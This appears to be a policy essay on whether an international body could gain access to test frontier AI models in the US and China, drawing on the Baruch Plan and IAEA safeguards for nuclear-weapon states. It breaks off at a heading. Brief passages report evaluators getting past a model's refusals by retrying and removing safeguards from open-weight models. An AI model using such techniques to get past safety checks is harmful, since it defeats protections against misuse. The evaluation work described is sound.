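# Could a multilateral body that evaluates frontier AI get access in the United States and China?

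## What a multilateral evaluation body would need from the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do, how it behaves and how well its protections against misuse hold. National bodies, chiefly in Britain and the United States, already do some of this work under voluntary agreements with the companies, but no international organisation does. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued in July 2026 that the United Nations should set up a small standing unit to do it. He asked why an assurance available to two countries should remain unavailable to the other 191.

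He also said the main obstacle is that the two countries developing frontier AI show little interest in giving a multilateral body access. Such a body would probably never test the most capable model of the day without the United States. If China stayed out, the body would miss the United States' strongest competitor and give the United States a good reason to leave, since only American companies would be providing access.

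The other members have little to bargain with. In most inspection regimes, each state allows inspection of something of its own in return for access to what the others have, but most states have no frontier model to offer. They do have markets, and Accascina thinks the companies would value a certificate trusted worldwide, partly because it might spare them from having to follow different rules in each country. That incentive is weaker for a government that sees AI as a matter of national security. The other members also have little control over the hardware. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Almost every leading AI chip comes from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, but Taiwan has no seat at the UN and depends on American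 support, so the other members could hardly use the chip supply to bargain.

Washington and Beijing could therefore each be persuaded mostly by what the other offers, but neither knows how much advantage it can safely risk. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down comfortably. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way will count any access that might help a rival, even slightly, as a loss.

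### Evaluation and verification

Evaluation measures what a model can do. Verification means checking whether a state or company has done what it declared or promised. For AI, this includes checking whether the tested model is the one in use and whether there are others. A body that only evaluates could test the model it receives and publish a sound report without knowing whether the company had put that version on sale, retrained it a week later or kept a stronger one back.

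ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, lists what outsiders could verify now or soon. They could check how much computing power ("compute") a developer has, where it is, and whether it is used to train models or run them. They could also check where training data came from and whether the developer followed its own testing procedures. Techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. For now, verification mostly covers hardware and procedure, while evaluation covers how a model behaves. Evaluation is enough for a body that only wants to inform its members, but a government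 that restrains its own programme on the strength of the results will want verification as well.

### Levels of access

Access comes in degrees, and the host gives up more, roughly speaking, with each one.

The lowest level of access is the public interface. Testers open an account like any customer, send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is called black-box access because the testers see neither the training nor the weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Testers learn what the released product does with its protections on. The company exposes only what it already sells, but a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. ChinaTalk puts one such campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges; several leading Chinese labs reject the general charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s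 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An evaluation needs far fewer than 151 million exchanges. But Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to hinder distillation, and evaluators often want to read that reasoning.

Pre-release black-box testing works the same way, but early enough for somebody to act on the result. The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, a developer can no longer monitor users, repair protections or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Pre-release testing requires the host to reveal in advance that a model exists, when it is due and how good it is.

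A developer can go further and switch off the model's safeguards, meaning the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests and the filters and monitoring around it. Tests then measure the model's underlying ability, which is what a thief or a patient attacker would get, rather than the product. The difference is sometimes slight. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. For a closely guarded American model the difference is presumably larger, and so is the concession, since officials of an international body could then use a capability that the company keeps from its own customers.

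White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights and internal workings. They can retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, and they can take a digital fingerprint of the weights to compare later with the model in service. The host risks having the model stolen. Testers can prove little about a model's internal workings with present techniques, so they currently gain less from white-box access than the risk would suggest, except when they need to retrain or fingerprint the model.

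Training records and interviews with staff would show how a company made a model, which tests the model failed and whether the company has other models. They would also reveal the company's methods, which the industry guards more closely every year. Developers withheld training code for about half of notable models in 2020 and, by Stanford HAI's count, for 80 of 95 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size and training time of several of their largest systems.

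The last kind of access is to data centres. Inspectors or meters on site could show how much compute an operator has and, to some extent, how it is used, which is probably the best check on undeclared training. This is less intrusive than white-box access in one respect, because it doesn't require seeing any model. But the location and capacity of a country's compute can reveal other strategic secrets, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the conflict between transparency and security is sharpest here.

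Anyone can download open weights and get white-box access without permission, and the model's safeguards are often easy to remove. This allowed CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to run DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it chose. For released models, China is therefore often more open to evaluators than the United States. But downloading the weights doesn't give evaluators training records or access to anything the company has not yet released. Chinese developers also don't release the weights of every model. Alibaba, for example, has offered Qwen3-Max only through an interface.

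The minimum access a multilateral body would need to be useful differs slightly between the two countries. It would need pre-release testing with model safeguards off from the United States. It would need the same from China for closed models, and access to open-weight models before their weights are published. The British and American institutes managed something close to this from outside China in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from before the weights came out. The developer set this eleven-day window, which is short for testing. The body would also need access to records and data centres once members want verification.

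### How concentrated the frontier is

The web edition of the Stanford chapter lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. The PDF edition of April 2026 lists 50 and 30, from a snapshot taken on 12 February. The counts probably differ because the research organisation Epoch AI keeps adding models to the database behind them. In the PDF edition, South Korea comes third with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Epoch's staff pick notable models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the counts include many models that were never at the frontier.

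The most capable models are even more concentrated. Epoch also combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index, and every model that topped it from 2023 to at least the end of 2025 was American. On a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points in late November 2026 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI, Google and Meta had models in between.

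Other measures make the two countries look nearly level. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. On Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the best Chinese model by 1,527 points to 1,488 in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader in about 56% of pairings. But these votes measure what users like, and users can like a model that cannot do the hardest tasks, which are the ones an evaluation body would care about.

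A lag in months is easier to interpret, though published estimates vary widely. Epoch AI has two figures that measure different things, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the estimate DeepSeek gave in its technical paper.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against the American frontier, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
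| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models against closed ones, cyber tasks only, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models in five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 against the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
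| ChinaTalk | China against the United States overall, 2026 | 6 to 7 months, plus about 2 for unreleased models |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch's four-month figure is the gap between open and closed models regardless of country, so an American open-weight model can narrow it but a Chinese closed model cannot. UK AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. ChinaTalk's figure does not independently confirm Epoch's, because it starts with Epoch's seven-month estimate and adds a personal estimate to account for models that American companies have built but not released.

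The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as American models two months older. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek came close to the best American model on a public science test, 90% against 96%, but fell far behind on an unpublished programming test, 44% against 78%. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because developers can train towards public tests and choose which results to publish, and CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance. But CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, and DeepSeek has a product to sell. Much of the case for a multilateral evaluator rests on disagreements like this one, in which every available evaluator has a stake in the result.

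China's lag may be growing. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of around 13 months, which distillation cuts by about six and a half. If so, access to the outputs of American models saves Chinese developers about half a year, and Washington has reason to worry even about black-box access. Tom's Hardware expects tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation to extend the lag to as much as nine months. A wider gap would make American models more interesting to Beijing and Chinese models less interesting to Washington, which would not help the two governments agree on a trade.

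A body also could not evaluate only American models and treat them as a preview of Chinese ones. The lag between them indicates roughly when a Chinese model will reach a given ability, but not how that model will behave or whether its safeguards will hold.

### Who can grant access

In the United States, a multilateral body would need access to private companies, because the government does not own the frontier models. The government can currently block that access more easily than it can compel it. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October 2026, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no federal law specifically obliges companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. But the government does control exports. According to Accascina, an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone in the summer of 2026, and two weeks later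 the Commerce Department allowed its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions. An international body would have foreign staff, some of them perhaps Chinese, so even a willing company could not let it in if the government objected.

The Chinese state has broad power over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe that power as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the main planning agency, with the commerce ministry in charge of technology exports. Much of the technical expertise is in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. A foreign evaluator would have to find out which of the government agencies could approve access on behalf of the others.

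### The nuclear agency as a model

Proposals for an AI evaluation body usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting for the material, monitoring it with instruments and inspecting the plants that handle it. Accascina wants an AI body to copy the benefit this gives states with no nuclear industry, which get an assurance they could never have produced themselves. He adds that such an agency also looked politically impossible in 1953, when nuclear capability was concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union, and that it came about because both decided they preferred that each could see what the other was doing.

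The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not give the nuclear powers a view of each other's weapons programmes. Its comprehensive inspections grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and bind the states that renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors only to civilian facilities that they list themselves. The United States and China hold the equivalent position in AI, which is the main weakness of using the IAEA as a model. The technical analogy is also loose, because missing plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, while copying a model's weights doesn't create one. Compute is the nearest thing AI has to nuclear material because it is physical, scarce and countable.

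## The Baruch Plan: international control proposed by the only nuclear power

Eleven years before the IAEA's founding, the United States proposed an international authority with far more power than the IAEA received. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once the authority was working. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-state body set up in January 1946, argued over the proposal for more than three years and never agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a ban on atomic weapons and some kind of international control, but they disagreed about how much outsiders could see and which of them should make concessions first.

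### Why inspection alone looked too weak

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the UN talks. The committee gave the main work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Another of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) records that after seven weeks they unanimously rejected as unworkable the obvious idea they had begun with, that states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check.

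The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was political. Civilian atomic programmes and bomb programmes use the same mines and plants for most of the process, so any country with its own civilian programme could turn it towards bombs. Its rivals would suspect it of doing so, and that fear would tempt them to start secret work of their own. The consultants thought that no system of inspection, however ingenious, could cope with such rivalry. Inspection would also be difficult in practice. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium that bombs need, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would inevitably see industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. The consultants also argued that good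 scientists would not want such a job, and that an agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology and be unable to search intelligently for factories that worked on principles it had not heard of.

They proposed ownership instead. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run every plant that made bomb material, and do its own research so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. States could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national uranium mine was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the consultants' work is usually known, explained that any visible mining by anyone but the Authority would itself be a danger signal.

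The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. The consultants estimated that a country that did so would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Leneice Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history for the US Congress, writes that one consultant imagined the other members going to war with conventional weapons and attacking the seized plant first.

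### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He thought the consultants' plan provided only a warning, perhaps as little as three months, and he also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators.

In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to wilfully obstructing the authority. He proposed that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to protect an offender. The veto let any of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, block the Council's decisions. Baruch stressed that he wanted to remove it only for atomic energy.

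Acheson's committee and the consultants had unanimously opposed adding sanctions, which they thought unworkable. They had a point, since punishing a great power would probably mean war whatever the voting rules were. The United States had itself insisted on the veto a year earlier, because it would not let other countries order its troops into action. The Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most votes at the UN, had even more reason to keep the veto.

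### Two opposite sequences

Baruch promised that once an adequate system of control was working effectively and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and share its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. He gave no date. Acheson's committee had been equally careful, writing that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when the authority opened.

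Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would also have six months to pass laws punishing violations. One UN committee would then work on exchanging scientific information and another on ways to make states comply. Joseph Nogee, a historian whom Wu quotes, thought this was no plan at all because the Soviets deliberately kept the form of control vague.

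| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | Set up the authority, survey and control uranium, admit inspectors | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Later | Transfer the production plants, end bomb-making, dispose of the bombs | Agree on a system of control |
| Left open | When the United States gives up its bombs | What inspectors may see, and whether a control treaty follows at all |

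The dispute can be reduced to an exchange in which the Soviet Union opens its territory and puts its uranium under the authority's control, and the United States gives up its bombs. Even if both governments prefer the completed exchange to no deal, one of them has to go first and then wait for the other.

Under the American sequence, the United States would keep its bombs, plants and expertise while the authority began its first job, finding and controlling uranium. That job would reveal where the Soviet deposits were and, if done well, would stop the crash bomb programme that Stalin had launched in August 1945. If Washington then decided that control was not yet adequate, the Soviet Union would have given up its route to a bomb and would still face an American monopoly. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had used this point to reassure American readers that if the plan broke down during the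 transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." The State Department published the report, so officials in Moscow could read it too.

Gromyko's sequence would have required the United States to give up its bombs first and wait for a treaty on control. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Nobody would have been watching Soviet laboratories in the meantime, and the Soviets themselves recognised that nothing guaranteed a second treaty on control. The United States would still have had the people who built the first bombs, and perhaps the nuclear fuel from inside them, so it would not have been helpless. Postponing control would also have created a problem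 for Moscow, which could not have sent anyone to check that the Americans had destroyed their bombs.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much trust either order required. Suppose each side values no deal at 0, the completed exchange at 1, and being stranded halfway at −4. If p is the probability that the other side does its part, going first is worth p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Neither government in 1946 would have thought the other nearly that reliable, so both would refuse to go first and end up with no deal, even though each would have preferred the exchange. Even if the gain were doubled, p would still have to exceed two-thirds.

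The usual remedy is to exchange things in smaller steps, so that each side risks less at a time and a side that cheats early loses whatever was still to come. The UN resolution that created the Commission called for separate stages, each building confidence for the next. The consultants had wanted to leave stages out of their report because they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan, but Acheson's committee insisted on including them.

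Stages help only if each side gives something up in every one, though. Under the American schedule, the Soviet Union would have made its most sensitive concession at the start, while the United States would at first have owed only scientific information. That information had some value, since Acheson's committee thought that explaining the proposals might alone save a capable rival as much as a year out of five. But the Soviets cared most about the bombs, which the United States would give up last. The Commission would also decide when each stage was complete, and most of its members sided with the United States.

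### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted to approve a report based largely on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable sent that day by the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946). Gromyko objected that a ban should come first, that the veto proposals amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Council, so the vote did not secure its adoption. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

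The Soviet position on inspection shifted during 1946. In July, Gromyko called inspection irreconcilable with national sovereignty. In October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to his delegation, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved this on 9 November, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

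The detailed Soviet terms followed on 11 June 1947. An American government summary, put online by the advocacy group ICAAD, describes an international commission with limited inspection rights, subject to the Security Council veto. The Soviets would accept periodic inspections of declared facilities but refused to let inspectors be stationed permanently in a country. The majority of the UN Commission complained that the proposals virtually ignored undeclared facilities. This was a serious gap because a state that meant to build a bomb secretly would be unlikely to declare the plant.

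It was still a concession, and the Americans made little effort to find out how far it went. Two days later Joseph Johnson, a State Department official, noted that the American delegate, Frederick Osborn, expected to defeat the Soviet attempt to have a committee study the proposals. The Soviets also suggested in 1947 that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain by not asking which cases. In September the Commission reaffirmed the American plan by ten votes to one.

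The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Wu dates the test to 23 September, the day Truman announced it. The UN talks ended that November.

### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about whether the plan ever had a chance. Some think the United States made a sincere offer that Stalin would have refused in any form. His bomb programme was already ten months old when Baruch spoke, and Gromyko recalled some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. In the Wilson Center account, David Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the UN talks closely, but he does not conclude from this that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Criticising Baruch while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped them deny Washington the political benefits of its monopoly. Soviet objections also went well beyond Baruch's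 additions. Gromyko called international ownership, an idea from Lilienthal's consultants, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and dropping the demand about the veto would have left it in the plan.

Others think the Americans framed the offer so that Moscow would refuse it and take the blame. Molotov made a similar charge at the time, calling the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Baruch added sanctions against the advice of the original plan's designers, and he would not compromise on the veto. Neither he nor his successors named a date for giving up the bombs. In July 1946 Truman wrote to him that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on early arms control negotiations at the State Department, thought the fight over the veto let the Soviets oppose the plan for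 the wrong reason, without having to argue about control itself.

This is better evidence that the terms were one-sided than that anyone wanted the plan to fail. Baruch had first hoped to propose general disarmament, and Byrnes had to talk him out of it, which suggests Baruch wasn't trying to provoke a refusal. Truman could have written his letter whether or not he ever meant to give up the bomb once he felt safe. The most likely explanation is probably that the Americans meant the offer, but only on terms that left them almost no risk, and that Stalin would have refused better terms too. Gromyko's recollection fits this, because he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. But Gromyko was recalling this long afterward, and Washington never tried the obvious test of offering a fixed date for destroying its bombs in return for inspection.

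### The leader and the follower

A country that admits inspectors before it has caught up shows its rival how far behind it is. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would also have lost the means to catch up. Stalin did better by waiting, because a Soviet bomb would give him something to trade.

The United States had the opposite problem. It wanted to give up its lead last, in case the deal failed, but the lead was shrinking and would soon be less useful in bargaining. American officials disagreed about how quickly it would disappear. Bush and James Conant, another wartime science adviser, had estimated in 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any rival could build a bomb in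 five years, but the Soviet Union tested one four years after Hiroshima.

An AI evaluation body would ask for much less than Baruch did. Letting outsiders test a model doesn't stop a company from training the next one, so China would not have to accept staying behind. The order in which the two countries gave access would still matter. If inspectors began with Chinese training records and data centres while American companies withheld their unreleased models, Beijing would have much the same complaint as Gromyko. If the American models came first, Washington would expose its lead before it got anything in return. If models from both countries were tested at the same time, neither would have to go first, although the United States would still have more to lose from a leak.

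## Nuclear safeguards in the states that already had the bomb

The Baruch Plan would have brought the leading atomic power under international control along with everyone else, which the IAEA never tried to do. The United States and China are two of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. Neither had to let inspectors in, but both did. Their reasons and the terms they set are probably the closest precedent for what an AI evaluation body would ask of them.

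### From supply contracts to a treaty duty

The IAEA's Statute let the agency apply safeguards only to material and equipment that it supplied or helped a country obtain, or elsewhere if the countries concerned asked. Its early rules, reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), likewise provided for inspections only where a state had signed an agreement with the agency, for example to receive fuel or a reactor. A country could therefore have one reactor under inspection and another, which it had built itself, that no outsider inspected.

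For the first few years the Soviet Union opposed even this much. Some developing countries did too, because safeguards seemed to let Western suppliers supervise their customers. Moscow changed its position in the early 1960s. By then both superpowers had large arsenals, and each had more to fear from new nuclear powers than from inspections of other countries' reactors. Moscow was particularly worried about a West German bomb. The two governments kept cooperating in this field despite their other quarrels, according to PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2024), a book by Russian and American scholars. Cooperation was easier because safeguards on third countries placed no restrictions on either of them.

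The NPT of 1968 turned this shared interest into law. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It does not require this of the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a standard text for these safeguards agreements, usually called INFCIRC/153. The IAEA reported that, at the end of 2024, only three of the treaty's non-nuclear members had not yet brought such an agreement into force.

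The countries with advanced nuclear industries also kept a large say in how the agency runs. They hold 13 of the 35 seats on its board by right (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), and the other members elect the remaining 22.

### What inspectors count

Safeguards start with the host country's own records. The operator of a plant measures the nuclear material that comes in, goes out and stays, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA along with details of the plant's design. Inspectors then compare these records with their own measurements. They also put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved anything.

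The accounting produces a single number for each part of a plant and each period, the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. According to its records, it should hold 130 kg, but a physical count finds 127 kg. If the measurements are accurate only to within about 4 kg, the 3 kg gap may be measurement error alone, but three such years in a row would add up to 9 kg. The IAEA therefore reports the margin of error along with the gap, and needs seals and cameras as well as scales.

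Whether 9 kg matters depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The agency can use this unit to work out how precisely to measure and how often to visit to catch the loss of one bomb's worth in time.

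The count also remains useful after inspectors lose access, because they still know how much material to ask about. The IAEA stopped its checks in Iran when Israel attacked the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. Nearly a year later, Shafaq News reported, citing Reuters, the agency was still asking about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That uranium contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. This matches the agency's estimate that the uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

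A state's nuclear material accounts cannot reveal a plant that the state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material was under safeguards. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

AI has no unit as stable as the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which will still be about eight kilograms in two years. A threshold for training compute looks similar, but developers keep getting more out of the same compute, so a threshold that identifies dangerous models this year may miss them by then.

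### Why the United States volunteered

Article III required inspections in countries whose companies competed with American ones. During the treaty talks, West Germany, Japan and others with growing nuclear industries complained that inspectors would interrupt work at their plants and might pass industrial secrets to competitors, while firms in the nuclear-weapon states would face neither problem. The complaint mattered to Washington because these were the countries it most wanted to forgo nuclear weapons.

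President Lyndon Johnson replied in December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all US nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". The offer would take effect once safeguards under the treaty were in general use. According to the preamble to the agreement between the IAEA and the United States, the purpose was to encourage other countries to join the treaty by showing that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* likewise traces the arrangement to concerns that arose in the treaty talks.

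The United States opened its civilian plants to inspection mainly to persuade its allies. Johnson was asking American companies to accept some inconvenience so that other governments would accept a far larger restriction. The offer did not depend on the Soviet Union opening anything, and it would have done little to reassure Moscow, because American bombs and the plants that made them stayed off limits.

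The United States took thirteen years to keep its promise. The two sides signed the agreement in November 1977, and President Carter sent it to the Senate in February 1978. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the Senate consented unanimously in July 1980. The agreement entered into force that December, more than ten years after the treaty it was meant to promote.

China was the last of the five to offer its civilian plants for inspection. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and in September 1985 told the agency's annual conference that it would put some of them under safeguards. The announcement surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, and followed the first inspection of a Soviet civilian plant. China didn't join the NPT until 1992, so it wasn't making the offer to win support for a treaty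 of its own. But it was starting to buy foreign reactors, and the preamble to its agreement mentions the offer alongside a promise to use imported nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, which suggests that access to foreign technology was part of the reason. China may also have found it awkward to be the only one of the five without inspectors.

### The American and Chinese agreements compared

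Both agreements are voluntary offer agreements, and long stretches of them are nearly identical. The main difference is that the United States has to list every nuclear facility that lacks direct national security significance, while China chooses which of its peaceful facilities to list. The IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988* (1989), the Spanish version of the Chinese agreement, describes the offer as covering "algunas", or some, of China's civilian installations.

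| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force | December 1980 | September 1989 |
| What goes on the list | All facilities except those with direct national security significance | Peaceful facilities that China designates |
| Who chooses from the list | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| Removing a facility | The host may do so as it sees fit | The host may do so as it sees fit |
| Most disputes | Either side can demand binding arbitration | Arbitration only if both sides agree |
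| Under safeguards in 2024 | One storage facility | One power reactor and one enrichment plant |

The American exclusion is narrower as written, but the United States decides for itself what counts as national security. Both governments can also remove nuclear material from an inspected plant if they tell the IAEA. In exceptional circumstances, the United States may remove a whole facility from the list without advance notice. Safeguards end once the material or facility is removed.

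Inspectors therefore check a very different promise from the one they check in a non-nuclear state. In Japan, they look for signs that nuclear material has gone into weapons, while in the United States or China they look for material that has left a listed plant without the required paperwork. If the paperwork is in order, the host may lawfully use the material to make a bomb, so either country could expand its arsenal for decades without breaking its agreement.

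The host governments got several further protections. They can reject any individual inspector, although the IAEA's board can take up the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors must study the documents on the host's premises and leave them there. The agency may publish summaries about the inspected material only if the host agrees. Most of these terms come from the standard agreement, so states without the bomb have them too. In 2025, Iran defended barring several inspectors by citing the article in its own agreement that lets it refuse them.

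Only the American agreement requires the IAEA, when choosing plants, to take account of the US government's duty not to discriminate between similar American companies. An AI body would probably need a similar clause, because OpenAI would object to a test that Google and Anthropic avoided.

### How much the IAEA inspects

Few nuclear facilities in the five countries are under safeguards. The latest figures in Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of disarmament and non-proliferation (2026) come from the IAEA's report for 2024: two facilities in China, three in France, three in Britain, one in Russia and one in the United States. The American facility stores nuclear material. The IAEA's count includes none of the country's more than ninety power reactors.

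The low number is partly the agency's choice. Under both preambles, it should spend no more than the agreement's purpose requires, and it learns little by confirming that a country with thousands of warheads hasn't diverted fuel from a power station. France, for example, had 17 facilities open to regular inspection in 2024. The IAEA picked three, and inspectors made ten visits and spent 61 working days there. Britain's regulator counted 37 inspections that year. The IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections, so outsiders cannot easily compare the effort it puts into inspecting the United States and China.

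For 2024, the agency found that material in the selected facilities of all five countries had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. It drew no conclusion about the countries' civilian programmes as a whole.

India had 16 facilities under safeguards in 2024, more than the five recognised nuclear powers combined. India also has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, and for decades the main exporters of nuclear technology refused to trade with it. They lifted the restriction in 2008, after India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. The comparison suggests that a nuclear-armed state will accept wider inspection if it gets something valuable in return. The United States and China already had full access to nuclear trade by then, so nobody could offer them the same bargain.

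The unequal treatment still causes disputes. At a 2025 meeting of NPT members, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. Many of the same countries resist new inspection duties for themselves. Brazil argued at the meeting that the strictest form of inspection should become mandatory for all countries only once none of them has nuclear weapons.

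An AI agreement on this pattern would be fairly easy for Washington and Beijing to sign. Each would list some models, the evaluation body would choose which to test, and either government could take a model off its list. The body would gain experience, staff whom both governments had accepted, and an agreed way of handling secrets. But it could easily miss the models that mattered most. A frontier model that can break into well-defended computer networks has national security significance by almost any definition, and a government could exclude it on that ground before release. The body could then test only models that customers were already using. The agreement would also need a rule that the nuclear agreements lack, requiring a government that withdraws a model to disclose at least that a stronger one exists.

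### The additional protocols

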